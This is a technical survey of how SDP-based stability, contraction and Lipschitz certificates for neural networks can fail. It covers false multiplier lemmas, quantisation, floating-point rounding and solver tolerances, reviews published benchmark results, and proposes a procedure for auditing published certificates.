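LipSDP, a method by Fazlyab and colleagues, bounds the Lipschitz constant of a feedforward network with an SDP much like the stability LMI. Its most accurate version, as first published, added multipliers that couple pairs of neurons. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020), Pauli, Koch and colleagues showed that this version can certify a false bound even when the solver makes no error.

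Their counterexample has one input, two tanh neurons and one output:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

It approximates a cosine between −π/2 and π/2, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. Write W₀ = (−1, −1) for the column of input weights and W₁ = (−1, 1) for the row of output weights. LipSDP certifies the bound L if some admissible matrix T satisfies

```
|  L²       −W₀ᵀT       |
| −TW₀    2T − W₁ᵀW₁   |  ⪰ 0
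```

The coupled version admits the matrix T with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Since TW₀ is zero and W₁ᵀW₁ equals T, the matrix in the inequality is block diagonal, with blocks L² and T. It is therefore positive semidefinite for every L, however small. This can be checked in exact arithmetic because the entries of T and the weights are whole numbers.

Adding a margin doesn't fix the problem either. For L = 0.1, adding 0.005 to both diagonal entries of T gives a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is about 0.003, which would easily pass Rump's test. The certified bound would then limit any change in the output to a tenth of the change in the input, but f falls from 1.02 to 0.46 as x goes from 0 to 1.

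The error lies in a lemma about the multipliers. Let Δv and Δw be the changes in a neuron's input and output between two runs of the network. The coupled multiplier assumes that any two neurons satisfy

(Δw₁ − Δw₂)(Δv₁ − Δv₂) ≥ (Δw₁ − Δw₂)².

Pauli and colleagues refute this with two ReLU neurons. The input of one rises from −1.5 to 0, so its output stays at zero. The input of the other rises from 0 to 1, and so does its output. The left side is then −0.5 and the right side is 1. (They give −2 for the full multiplier term, which is actually −3, but any negative value refutes the lemma.)

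Restricting T to diagonal matrices makes the theorem correct. For this network, choosing T = I then proves the bound L = 1, close to the true value of 0.93. Multiplying the norms of the two weight matrices gives a looser bound of 2.

The same inequality without the Δs is true when both neurons have the same activation and no bias, because the slope of the activation between v₁ and v₂ is at most 1. Coupled multipliers can therefore prove that x⁺ = Ax + Bφ(Cx) decays to zero, but they can't prove that it is contracting. With a diagonal Λ, one matrix proves both properties, so a user who adds coupling for accuracy loses the proof of contraction without a warning from the solver.

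Evaluating each multiplier term at random pairs of inputs would have exposed the false lemma. When one ReLU neuron is active and the other is inactive for both inputs in a pair, the inequality fails if the two neurons' pre-activations change in the same direction from one input to the other, which happens about half the time.

A certificate can also satisfy a correct inequality and prove nothing, because the theorem has a further condition. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, consider the system x⁺ = 2x, which is plainly unstable, on the interval from −½ to ½. The function V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5 is never negative, and

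V(x) − V(2x) = 4.8x² − 3x⁴,

which is positive everywhere on the interval except at zero. The local stability SDP accepts this V. But V has a local maximum at zero, so it decreases because the state is moving away.

The missing condition is that some region V ≤ γ must contain zero and lie inside the interval. No such region exists here because V is 3.2 at zero and only 2.8 at the ends. With a quadratic V, the requirement P ≻ 0 rules out a maximum at zero, but a local certificate still needs an ellipsoid that fits inside the region where the slope bounds hold. This containment is a separate inequality that needs the same rigorous check as S.

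### Weights that change on the way to the device

An engineer may solve the LMI with double-precision weights, then store the network in single precision or quantise it by rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. The margin determines how much the weights can change before the certificate may no longer hold.

Write H = [A B], and let ΔH and ΔC be the changes in H and C. With the same P and Λ, the new stability matrix is

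```
S − HᵀPΔH − ΔHᵀPH − ΔHᵀPΔH − |  0     ΔCᵀΛ |
                              |  ΛΔC    0   |
```

Suppose that P ⪯ κI, that no multiplier exceeds ℓ, and that H, ΔH and ΔC stretch a vector by at most s, h and c. The size of the whole change is then at most κ(2sh + h²) + ℓc. If μ is the margin, the certificate survives whenever

κ(2sh + h²) + ℓc < μ.

For the one-state network with b = 0.4, p = 1 and λ = 0.55, s is √0.41 ≈ 0.64 and μ is 0.089. With C unchanged, the condition is 1.28h + h² < 0.089, which holds for h up to 0.066. Testing S directly shows that the same p and λ remain valid until b reaches 0.498, so the bound gives about two thirds of the true allowance.

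The next table shows how b changes with the number format. The integer formats store each weight as a whole number times a step size, which is chosen so that the largest weight, 0.5, is represented exactly.

| Format | Stored value of 0.4 | Change | Certificate still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 0.400000006 | 6·10⁻⁹ | yes |
| Half precision | 0.3999 | 0.0001 | yes |
| 8-bit integers, −127 to 127 | 0.4016 | 0.0016 | yes |
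| 4-bit integers, −7 to 7 | 0.4286 | 0.029 | yes |
| 2-bit integers, −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | no |

In the last row, a positive state no longer decays. Networks that decay more slowly tolerate much smaller changes. At b = 0.4999, the largest margin with p = 1 is 0.0001, which allows a change of 0.00007. Half precision rounds 0.4999 to exactly 0.5, so a state that should decay stays constant instead.

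Suppose that in the 100 × 100 example κ = 100, the padding is 10⁻³, the multipliers are at most 100, and the matrices H and C stretch vectors by at most 2. Rounding to single precision changes each weight by at most 6·10⁻⁸ of its value, so the bound on the change in S is about 4·10⁻⁴, less than half the padding. In half precision the bound is 8,192 times larger, about 3.4, so the old certificate does not show that the rounded network is stable.

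The best remedy is to run the whole check on the stored weights. If it fails, the user can solve the LMI again for those weights. An interval version is useful when the final weights aren't known yet. Zhang and Xu, in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, treat a fixed neural controller attached to a machine whose matrices are known only to lie within given intervals. They rewrite the inequality so that it is linear in those matrices. In the notation used here, the rewritten matrix is

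```
K = |  ρ²P    −CᵀΛ    AᵀP |
    | −ΛC      2Λ     BᵀP |
    |  PA      PB      P  |
```

K is positive definite exactly when P and S both are. Because K is linear in the interval entries, it is enough to test the corners, where every entry is at one end of its interval. A machine with n states and m inputs has up to 2ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁾ corners. With one input, that is 64 for two states and 4,096 for three. Zhang and Xu therefore also derive three weaker conditions that avoid listing the corners.

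Their theorem covers the machine's matrices but not the network's weights. For fixed P and Λ, however, K is jointly linear in A, B and C, so interval arithmetic can enclose K for all weights within half a quantisation step of their nominal values. One run of Rump's test then covers all those networks, though this needs more margin than testing only the corners of the weight range.

Quantising the activation's output by rounding to the nearest step can turn a ReLU output of 0.6 steps into 1. That is more than the neuron's input v, so the output w no longer lies between 0 and v. Rounding toward zero keeps w in that range, so the proof of decay still holds. The proof of contraction fails with either kind of rounding, because the quantised activation has jumps, where no slope bound applies.

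### Networks that are stable by construction

Some networks satisfy their LMI for any parameter values that training produces. The best-known example is the recurrent equilibrium network of Revay, Wang and Manchester. Its neurons can feed one another within a step, so that w = φ(Cx + Dw), and it is called an equilibrium network because w must solve this equation.

Training works on an unrestricted matrix X. The program computes XᵀX + εI, which is positive definite for any X, and reads off the blocks

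```
| E + Eᵀ − Q/ρ²    −Kᵀ             Fᵀ |
| −K                2Λ − N − Nᵀ    Gᵀ |
|  F                G              Q  |
```

It then recovers the weights as A = E⁻¹F, B = E⁻¹G, C = Λ⁻¹K and D = Λ⁻¹N, where K is a block of the large matrix and not the K used above. If the large matrix is positive definite, then the contraction LMI holds at rate ρ with P = EᵀQ⁻¹E. The proof uses the inequality ρ²EᵀQ⁻¹E ⪰ E + Eᵀ − Q/ρ², which holds for any E and any Q ≻ 0.

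In exact arithmetic that is enough, but the exported A and B come from a computed inverse of E. Their relative error is roughly the unit roundoff times the condition number of E, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which E stretches a vector. In single precision with a condition number of 10⁵, that error is about 0.6%, which can push an eigenvalue of 0.999 past 1. The term εI may not prevent this, because rounding can erase it. If a diagonal entry of XᵀX is 100 and ε is 10⁻⁶, adding them in single precision returns 100.

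One can close this gap without analysing the inverse by taking the exported A, B, C and D as the network, computing P = EᵀQ⁻¹E in double precision, and checking P and Λ like any other candidate. The stability matrix changes only in its lower right block, which becomes 2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ − BᵀPB. Errors in the inverse then reduce the margin, and the check on S shows whether enough is left. Detailleur and colleagues also prove that their sum-of-squares method applies to controllers of this type, so a user can look for a more general V if the built-in one fails.

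The device must also solve w = φ(Cx + Dw) at each time step. If D is strictly lower triangular, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, so the device computes them in order. Otherwise it has to iterate, and stopping early adds an error at every time step.

### Rounding at every step

Even with the right weights, the device computes x⁺ = Ax + Bφ(Cx) + d, where d collects the rounding errors of the step. Suppose the certificate proves a decay rate ρ < 1 and that √V(d) is at most δ. Since √V is a norm, the triangle inequality gives

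√V(x⁺) ≤ ρ√V(x) + δ,

and after k steps

√V(xₖ) ≤ ρᵏ√V(x₀) + δ(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ).

The first term tends to zero, so the state converges to the ellipsoid √V ≤ δ/(1 − ρ). If I ⪯ P ⪯ κI and the rounding error has length at most r, the state is within √κ·r/(1 − ρ) of zero in the limit. By the same inequality, a state that starts with √V ≤ R stays in that ellipsoid despite rounding as long as R ≥ δ/(1 − ρ). This matters for the control programs that Roux studies, where the claim to be proved is that the state stays in the ellipsoid.

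A certificate with ρ = 1 and margin μ also implies a rate of √(1 − μ/κ), because V falls by at least μ‖x‖² ≥ (μ/κ)V at each step. For κ = 100 and μ = 10⁻³, using this rate as ρ makes the factor 1/(1 − ρ) about 200,000, so rounding could in principle accumulate to about 200,000 times the error of one step. Certifying a rate below 1 directly usually gives a much smaller neighbourhood.

In floating point, d shrinks along with the state. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, states the earlier rounding bound for matrix products in terms of the computed product fl(Wz):

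fl(Wz) = (W + ΔW)z + e,  with |ΔW| ≤ γ|W| entry by entry and γ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

Here n is the length of each row, and u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻¹¹ in half precision. The vector e is nonzero only when products are too small to be represented as normal floating-point numbers.

Apart from e, rounding is equivalent to a small change in the weights that differs at every step. The condition κ(2sh + h²) + ℓc < μ covers this case because one pair (P, Λ) proves the decrease for all nearby weights, including weights that vary. ReLU adds no error, and the relative error of a computed tanh counts as a further change in B. For the 100 × 100 example, the worst-case change in S is about 0.04 in single precision, far more than the padding of 10⁻³, and about 7·10⁻¹¹ in double precision. A user who runs such a network in single precision should therefore ask for a larger margin or accept a weaker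 guarantee.

The model assumes that nothing overflows. For a feedforward network, Murray checks this layer by layer. In a stable loop, one check is enough because the certificate bounds the state's length at all times by √κ times its initial length plus the size of the neighbourhood above.

The remaining term e can stop a state from ever reaching zero. Near the bottom of the floating-point range, numbers are whole multiples of a smallest unit, which is 2⁻¹⁴⁹ in single precision. Take the one-state network with b = 0.4 and a state of 7 units. Half of 7 is 3.5, which rounds to 4 because ties go to the even number, and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, which rounds to 3. The sum is 7 again, so the state stays at 7 units. Every larger state also falls to 7 units and stays there. This is close to the bound above, which gives 10 units, because two roundings of at most half a unit add an error of at most one unit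 per step and 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

In single precision, 7 units is about 10⁻⁴⁴, which is negligible. But the argument uses only whole numbers, so it also applies to a device that stores the state in 8 bits. If the range is −1 to 1, the unit is 1/128 and the state gets stuck at 7 units, or about 0.055. Contraction also fails, because a state of 2 units repeats forever too, so trajectories that start at 2 and 7 units never approach each other.

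Rounding toward zero can restore convergence. Suppose P is diagonal and the device adds up the products exactly, then rounds only the finished state toward zero. Rounding then shrinks each component or leaves it unchanged, so it cannot raise V. V keeps falling until the state is zero, which takes finitely many steps because only finitely many states lie below any level of V.

A network with a constant input settles at a nonzero state x*, where the relative errors don't shrink. The neighbourhood is roughly u‖x*‖/(1 − ρ), multiplied by factors for the network's size and for κ.

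### Evidence from Lipschitz certificates

Experiments on Lipschitz certificates for image classifiers show how these gaps behave in practice. Such a certificate concerns robustness, which Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define as the prediction staying the same for every input within a given distance of one particular input. If L is the network's Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm, the prediction can't change within a distance of

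(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L).

This doesn't determine whether a network in a loop is stable. The classifier runs once, so rounding errors pass through a fixed number of layers, and any finite L gives some certificate. In a loop, new rounding errors enter at every step, and a map with L above 1 may or may not be stable. The failure rates below therefore don't estimate how often stability certificates fail, though the same failure mechanisms can occur in both settings.

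Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier by Leino and colleagues and found three flaws:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it. When a layer's weights are small, this makes its norm come out too low.
- A mistake in the comparison of scores certified any output whose scores are all equal, at any distance.
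- With weights around 10⁻³⁸, rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of zero, which certifies everything.

To exploit the first flaw, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary network for handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. For 8,682 of these images, they found inputs within that distance that the network classified differently.

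The certifier also computes each layer's norm by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so even a correct implementation doesn't give an upper bound. Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. Gram iteration repeatedly replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, whose norm is the square of M's, then bounds the norm of the result by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They wrote the new certifier in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks proofs about the program, and ran it in exact fractions. The new certifier certified 95.74% of the digit images at a distance of 0.3, 0.02 percentage points fewer than the unverified program. Computing the norms for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, took 19 hours.

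Their proof assumes that the network computes with real numbers. Murray tested whether that matters for ordinary networks in single precision. He found false certificates only at distances between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶, and a search among 8-bit images at the usual distances found none. He then added a bias of a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. The two almost cancel in real arithmetic, and accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verified certifier still accepted 9,549 images, but for 24 of them Murray found a nearby image that the network classifies differently. The same change produced 204 false certificates for a network that classifies clothing and 370 for the CIFAR-10 network, which is 7.9% of the images certified for the latter.

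The attack works because rounding errors are proportional to the numbers being added, not to their sum. The same effect occurs in a loop where Ax and Bw are large and nearly cancel, and the bound on |ΔW| accounts for it.

A larger Lipschitz constant can't cover the errors, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's method keeps the real-arithmetic constant and subtracts the rounding separately. It certifies an input x at distance ε if, for every competing class,

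margin(x) − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

Here the margin is the computed difference between the winning score and the competitor's, and L bounds how fast that difference can change. E₁ bounds the rounding error of the difference at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. Both come from a recursion over the layers, Dₖ = αₖDₖ₋₁ + βₖ, where αₖ is slightly more than the norm of layer k and βₖ is the error that layer adds. The recursion has the same form as the inequality for √V, but with a different factor at each layer. An optional second stage also runs the network once in double precision, measures the actual difference, and uses it to tighten E₁ and E₂.

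The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified with the network running in single precision.

| Test set | Distance | Rounding ignored | Rounding covered | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
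| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The method rejected every certificate for which Murray had a counterexample. It lost heavily on CIFAR-10, where the norm of an input is about 207 times the distance to be certified, and rounding error grows with that norm. For the 62-class character set the ratio is 35, and the loss is about one point. Both networks have the same architecture, so network size doesn't explain the difference. In half precision the method certified nothing on any of the test sets.

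Murray also reduced the time for the CIFAR-10 norms to 19.5 seconds by running Gram iteration in double precision and adding a bound on its rounding error. He proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), but a separate Python implementation without a proof produced these numbers. He checked the part it shares with the verified certifier against that certifier's reference outputs.

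## How many published certificates would pass

Nobody seems to know how many would pass, because no published study appears to have re-checked a sample of neural stability certificates with error-bounded or exact arithmetic. Someone may have done this in a thesis, or in the appendix of a paper about something else, where a literature search would easily miss it. Without a pass rate to cite, any estimate has to rest on neighbouring fields where people have run such checks.

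Pass rates from program verification and from the general test collections for SDP solvers don't carry over directly to neural-network stability certificates. Some collections contain only true claims, so their pass rates don't reflect certificates issued for false ones. Many of the problems are in equality form, which makes failures look more common than they would be for a stability LMI.

### Loop invariants from earlier papers

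The closest thing to an audit of published certificates covers a set of loop invariants, which researchers search for with SDP solvers, as they do for Lyapunov functions. Roux and colleagues describe these solvers' results in program verification as "often unreliable".

Roux tested ValidSDP on 42 polynomial inequalities. Eighteen concern loop invariants from two earlier papers. The polynomial in each invariant is fixed, and the tool has to prove that it is nonnegative when the program starts and stays nonnegative after every pass through the loop. Another 17 come from Flyspeck, the project that produced a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. The other seven are bounds on polynomials over boxes.

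| Group | Problems | Proved | False | True, but not proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds over boxes | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flyspeck inequalities | 17 | 13 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Loop invariants | 18 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

These counts are for the version of the check that runs outside Coq. Inside Coq, the check of one loop invariant timed out at 900 seconds.

Of the 18 invariants, at least three are false, and Roux says counterexamples to them are easy to find. At least ten are true. The other five are undecided, so between 17% and 44% of the invariants are false.

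We can infer little about neural networks from these percentages. Roux chose the problems to compare tools, not to estimate a rate, and there are only 18 of them. The invariants are also harder to get right than a typical stability LMI. They are in equality form, and the polynomials in the inequalities have degrees of up to 30, whereas most neural certificates use a quadratic V. But the programs have at most four variables, far fewer than most networks have states and neurons.

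The tool kept the polynomial fixed and searched for new multipliers, so a success means that a certificate passes after part of the problem is solved again. It doesn't show whether the original solver's output would have passed.

### Control programs

Roux also helped add the floating-point check to Alt-Ergo, an automatic prover for program verification. The team ran the check on 168 test problems, both with Rump's test and with a method that rounds the solver's matrix to simple fractions.

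| Problems | Number | Proved with Rump's test | Proved by exact rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control programs written in C | 67 | 63 | 13 |
| The same programs, inequality only | 67 | 67 | 15 |
| Flyspeck inequalities | 20 | 19 | 3 |
| Global optimisation | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 168 | 163 | 36 |

The control programs closely resemble stability certificates. Each claim is that a quadratic function of up to a dozen state variables stays below a limit. Rump's test confirmed every claim once the team removed the C code, so the four failures in the first row must come from the handling of the C program, not from the inequality.

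However, the team had removed every problem known to be false, so a false certificate was unlikely to appear. The 67 out of 67 result means the check rarely rejects a true quadratic claim when there is some margin, but it doesn't show how many published claims are true.

The last column shows that an auditor who relied on exact rounding alone would have confirmed 21% of these claims. The auditor might then have concluded that most of the rest were wrong, but a failed check only counts against a certificate if someone also shows that no valid one exists nearby.

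The results were much weaker on the problems from SMT-COMP, the competition for automatic provers of this kind. Of 6,549 problems about real numbers, Alt-Ergo with Rump's test proved 4,015, which is only 444 more than Alt-Ergo without it. Z3 proved 5,355. Roux found that the most common cause of failure was an SDP with no strictly feasible point. For example, one problem asks for a proof that

y(2 + 2d − y) ≤ 1 + d(2 + d) + x².

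The right side minus the left is (1 + d − y)² + x², so the claim is true and has a one-line proof by hand. But the two sides are equal when y = 1 + d and x = 0, so a check that needs a margin cannot confirm it. A neural certificate for the smallest possible gain has the same problem, while one that claims only stability is more like the control programs.

### Control problems in the SDP test collections

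VSDP's results come from test collections where the solver minimises an objective, which normally leaves no margin. One of these collections, SDPLIB, includes eleven problems from control theory (control1 to control11). Härter and colleagues ran four solvers on each problem and computed rigorous bounds on the minimum. The table shows the gap between the upper and lower bounds, relative to the size of the bounds, for five of the problems.

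| Problem | Equations | SDPT3 | SeDuMi | SDPA | CSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| control1 | 21 | 9·10⁻¹⁰ | 9·10⁻⁹ | 6·10⁻⁸ | 6·10⁻⁹ |
| control4 | 231 | 2·10⁻⁵ | 4·10⁻⁶ | 4·10⁻⁶ | 3·10⁻⁶ |
| control7 | 666 | 1·10⁻⁵ | 7·10⁻⁵ | 9·10⁻⁶ | 8·10⁻⁷ |
| control10 | 1,326 | no upper bound | 9·10⁻³ | 2·10⁻⁵ | 2·10⁻⁶ |
| control11 | 1,596 | 1·10⁻⁴ | 7·10⁻³ | 2·10⁻⁵ | 4·10⁻⁴ |

VSDP proved both bounds in 43 of the 44 runs, all except control10 with SDPT3. In inequality form, control10 has 1,326 unknowns, one for each of its equations, and the network with 50 states and 50 neurons has 1,325.

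A stability LMI needs only a proof in inequality form, and this kind of proof succeeded in all 44 runs. The lower bound is such a proof, and on control10 the four lower bounds agree to about three parts in a million. The upper bound is a proof in equality form, and on the same problem SeDuMi's upper bound is 0.9% off and SDPT3's is missing.

Running times show roughly how often a solver's numbers pass without repair. When a candidate fails, VSDP tightens the problem and solves it again, which takes about as long as the original solve, while the check alone takes about 1% of that time. For the median SDPLIB problem with a margin, computing the lower bound took 1% of the solving time with SDPT3 and SDPA, but 126% with SeDuMi and 155% with CSDP. So more than half of the candidates from SDPT3 and SDPA probably passed without repair, while more than half of those from SeDuMi and CSDP probably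 did not. Härter and colleagues attribute this to where the solvers look for solutions. SDPT3 and SDPA look for points inside the solution set of the inequality form, while SeDuMi and CSDP look for points inside the solution set of the equality form.

Whether the published matrices for an optimised neural certificate pass may depend mostly on which solver produced them. Solving the semidefinite program again usually fixes the failures, though not with every solver.

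The other collections give a similar picture:

- In a collection of 26 problems from structural engineering, VSDP proved both bounds for 24. Härter and colleagues ran the five largest only with SDPT3.
- The DIMACS collection has about 50 problems, chosen to strain solvers. The median gap was below 10⁻⁷ for each solver, but for SeDuMi the largest gap was about twice the size of the bounds themselves. Härter and colleagues left out seven problems for lack of memory.
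- In the Netlib collection of linear programs, many of them from industry, 71% of the problems are ill-posed. For those, VSDP could not find a finite bound on one side or the other.

The 71% figure for Netlib suggests that practical problems often have no margin because of how people formulate them, but it doesn't imply that 71% of neural certificates would fail. In SDPLIB, the 32 ill-posed problems lack an upper bound, which belongs to the equality form. For one of them, gpp100, all four solvers still led to finite lower bounds, which agree to within 0.004%. A valid bound can also be too loose to be useful. On the similar problem gpp124-1, the lower bound was −13.8 with SeDuMi and 7.3 with the other three solvers.

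### Neural networks in robustness SDPs

The best data on solver failures for SDPs built from neural networks come from Ueda and colleagues, who studied robustness certificates for image classifiers. Besides their small test networks, they examined networks from earlier verification papers, which had two to nine layers of 100 neurons and were trained with three different methods. The SDPs for all of these networks had margins at or near zero, so the problem isn't limited to the small test networks.

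They also report that their modified SDPs solved 88% of the problems that existing methods could not solve, or 41% of all the problems. The existing methods therefore failed on about 47%. In these cases the solver stopped without a solution, so it produced no false certificate. An author who met such a failure would normally report no result for that network, and the failure would not appear in the literature.

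The figure almost certainly overstates the problem for stability certificates, because the margin of a robustness SDP shrinks with each layer, while the stability LMI used here has a single block of neurons.

### Claims with slack and claims at the edge

These results suggest that a published certificate's chance of passing depends mainly on what it claims. Claims that some P and Λ exist usually have slack, as long as P has a lower bound, while optimised claims lie on the boundary of the feasible set.

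La Bella and colleagues pose both feasibility and optimisation problems. Their global condition requires only a feasible solution of an LMI, whose unknowns are the inverses of P and Λ up to scaling. They use their regional conditions to seek the largest possible ellipsoid of safe starting points. They also use the conditions to design a feedback gain while minimising a measure of performance.

An example with one state shows what maximising the region does to the margin. Let sat(x) be x cut off at −1 and 1, and consider

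x⁺ = 1.5x − sat(x).

This is an unstable machine with a controller whose force is limited. If |x| is below 2, the state converges to zero. At x = 2 it stays where it is, and above 2 it grows without limit. To certify the region |x| ≤ r, let q = x − sat(x) be the part that the controller cuts off, so that x⁺ = 0.5x + q. Within the region, q lies between 0 and kx, where k = 1 − 1/r. With V = x² and a multiplier λ, the stability matrix is

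```
S = |  0.75        −0.5 − λk |
    | −0.5 − λk     2λ − 1   |
```

Substituting the vector (1, k) makes λ cancel, as it did in the earlier examples. The largest possible margin is

(0.75 − k − k²) / (1 + k²).

| Certified region | Largest margin |
|---|---|
| \|x\| ≤ 1.5 | 0.275 |
| \|x\| ≤ 1.9 | 0.042 |
| \|x\| ≤ 1.98 | 0.008 |
| \|x\| ≤ 2 | 0 |

A program that maximises r with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ can return a region that reaches 2.000000025. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, it can return 2.00025, and a state that starts there passes 3 after 21 steps. Both certificates are false as published. Reporting 1.98 instead would give up 1% of the region and leave a margin large enough for the tolerance of any of the usual solvers.

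Parameter sweeps are a less obvious case of the same thing. Authors often increase a network's weights or a machine's uncertainty until the solver reports "infeasible", and publish the last value that worked. Each run only tests feasibility, but the published value lies at the edge of the feasible range because the sweep stops there. For the one-state network, a sweep over b with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ can end slightly above the true limit of 0.5, or reach 0.6 or more if nothing stops p from shrinking.

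This can also distort comparisons between methods. If two papers test their conditions on the same networks, but one uses a looser tolerance or doesn't fix the scale of P, its condition will seem to certify more networks, and readers may mistake the difference for a theoretical advance.

The table below sorts some of the neural-network papers by what they claim. The sorting is based on each paper's problem statement, so it can help predict where a solver's answer will tend to lie, but it can't show whether any particular certificate is valid.

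| Paper | Claim | Form | Likely position of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Bella and colleagues, global condition | Convergence from every starting point | Inequality | Inside, if P has a lower limit |
| La Bella and colleagues, regional conditions | Convergence from a large ellipsoid | Inequality | On the edge when the ellipsoid is maximised |
| Hamelbeck and Schiffer | Smallest bound on a recurrent network's gain | Inequality | On the edge |
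| Detailleur and colleagues | Local stability with a polynomial V | Equality | On the edge when the region is maximised |

*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) covers both kinds of claim in one framework, for systems with polynomial dynamics and networks with activations such as ReLU. It also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every linear system with a ReLU controller, whether the system is stable. Researchers have little reason to publish a failed search for a certificate, because it doesn't show that the system is unstable. The literature therefore consists mostly of successful searches, and some of those are bound to have only just succeeded.

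### What a paper has to publish

Anyone can re-check a certificate within seconds if the paper provides the right files, but nobody seems to have counted how often neural network papers do so.

| Item | What it is for | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights, in binary | Building the exact matrix S | No check is possible, because retraining gives a different network |
| P and Λ, in binary | Testing the certificate as published | The checker has to solve the SDP again |
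| The script that builds the LMI | Finding the sign and scaling conventions | The checker may test a different inequality |
| Solver, modelling tool, versions and tolerances | Explaining a failure | A failure remains unexplained |
| Limits on P, padding and any backing off | Telling a deliberate margin from luck | The checker can only measure the margin |
| Smallest eigenvalue of S, recomputed from P and Λ | Warning the authors before they publish | A negative value can go unnoticed |

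Matrices printed in a paper are worse for checking than files because rounding can make a certificate fail. Suppose again that neither C nor [A B] stretches a vector by more than a factor of 2. By the earlier bound, rounding P and Λ to four decimals can lower the smallest eigenvalue of S by 0.0007 for a network with two states and by about 0.013 for one with 50. A padding of 10⁻³ would cover the first case but not the second. A small printed example can therefore pass even if nobody accounted for rounding, but a larger one may fail because of rounding alone.

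When a certificate uses the inverse of P as an unknown, as those of La Bella and colleagues do, the checker should test the LMI in the variables the solver used. Computing P first adds the rounding errors of a matrix inversion, which can be large when P is badly scaled. In a design problem, the authors usually also compute the feedback gain from the solver's output, so the certificate has to hold for the rounded gain they publish or install.

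Program verification researchers are more careful about numerical errors. *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) says that these errors inevitably make SDP-based verification potentially unsound, and lists three remedies: validating the solver's result with bounds on its error, checking the invariant afterwards with a symbolic tool such as Z3, and solving the SDP in infinite precision, which works only for small problems. The paper uses the second. Neural stability papers could check their certificates with less effort, since most would need only a single Cholesky factorisation.

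### An audit that would settle the matter

This question would take little work to answer relative to its importance. The arithmetic for a hundred certificates would take minutes, and most of the work would go into rebuilding the problems from the papers.

A survey should sample papers that use an SDP to claim stability, contraction, a region of attraction or a gain bound for a specific recurrent network or neural controller. Detailleur and colleagues describe the main families of methods. One encloses the states the system can reach, another describes the controller by quadratic constraints, as the stability matrix S does, and a third uses mixed-integer programs to compare the network with an existing robust controller. Mixed-integer programs also have tolerances, but they don't produce a matrix to test, so they need a separate study.

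The auditor should draw papers at random and then pick one certificate from each. The auditor should also sample feasibility claims and optimised claims separately, because a combined pass rate would mostly reflect the proportion of each kind in the sample.

**What to do with each certificate.** The auditor fixes the steps and all the settings in advance:

1. Ask the authors for the weights, the matrices and the script, if these aren't public.
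2. Compare the quadratic expression built from S with the network's own code at random states, to catch a wrongly assembled matrix.
3. Run the rigorous check on the published P and Λ. For a regional claim, also check that the ellipsoid fits inside the region where the slope bounds hold.
4. If the check fails, solve again with P between fixed limits and with padding. For an optimised claim, also loosen the published number by 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, and record the first value that passes.
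5. If that fails too, look for a proof that no certificate exists or for a trajectory that contradicts the claim.

Each certificate then falls into one of these groups:

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Passes as published | The claim and the matrices are both correct |
| Passes after solving again | The claim is correct, or nearly so, but the published matrices don't prove it |
| Fails | No certificate of the stated kind exists, or a trajectory contradicts the claim |
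| Undecided | The check fails, but so does the search for a disproof |
| Cannot be reproduced | The weights or the problem are missing |

For optimised claims in the second group, the auditor should report the amount of loosening next to the count. Loosening a gain bound by 0.01% rarely matters to an engineer, but the published bound is still false if the true gain exceeds it.

The audit also needs cases where the right answer is known. The unstable network with b = 0.6 and the certificate with p = 10⁻⁸ should fail at step 3. The same certificate multiplied by 10⁸ should also fail, which would show that the check doesn't depend on scale. A false bound from the coupled version of LipSDP should pass step 3, because its matrix inequality holds. Only step 2, which tests the multipliers against the network, can catch it, so if the audit misses this case, step 2 is too weak.

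If a share f of all certificates would fail, the chance that a random sample of 30 contains no failures is (1 − f)³⁰, which drops to 5% at f = 0.095. So if all 30 pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 9.5%. The table gives the 95% limit for other results.

| Certificates checked | Limit with no failures | Limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
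| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
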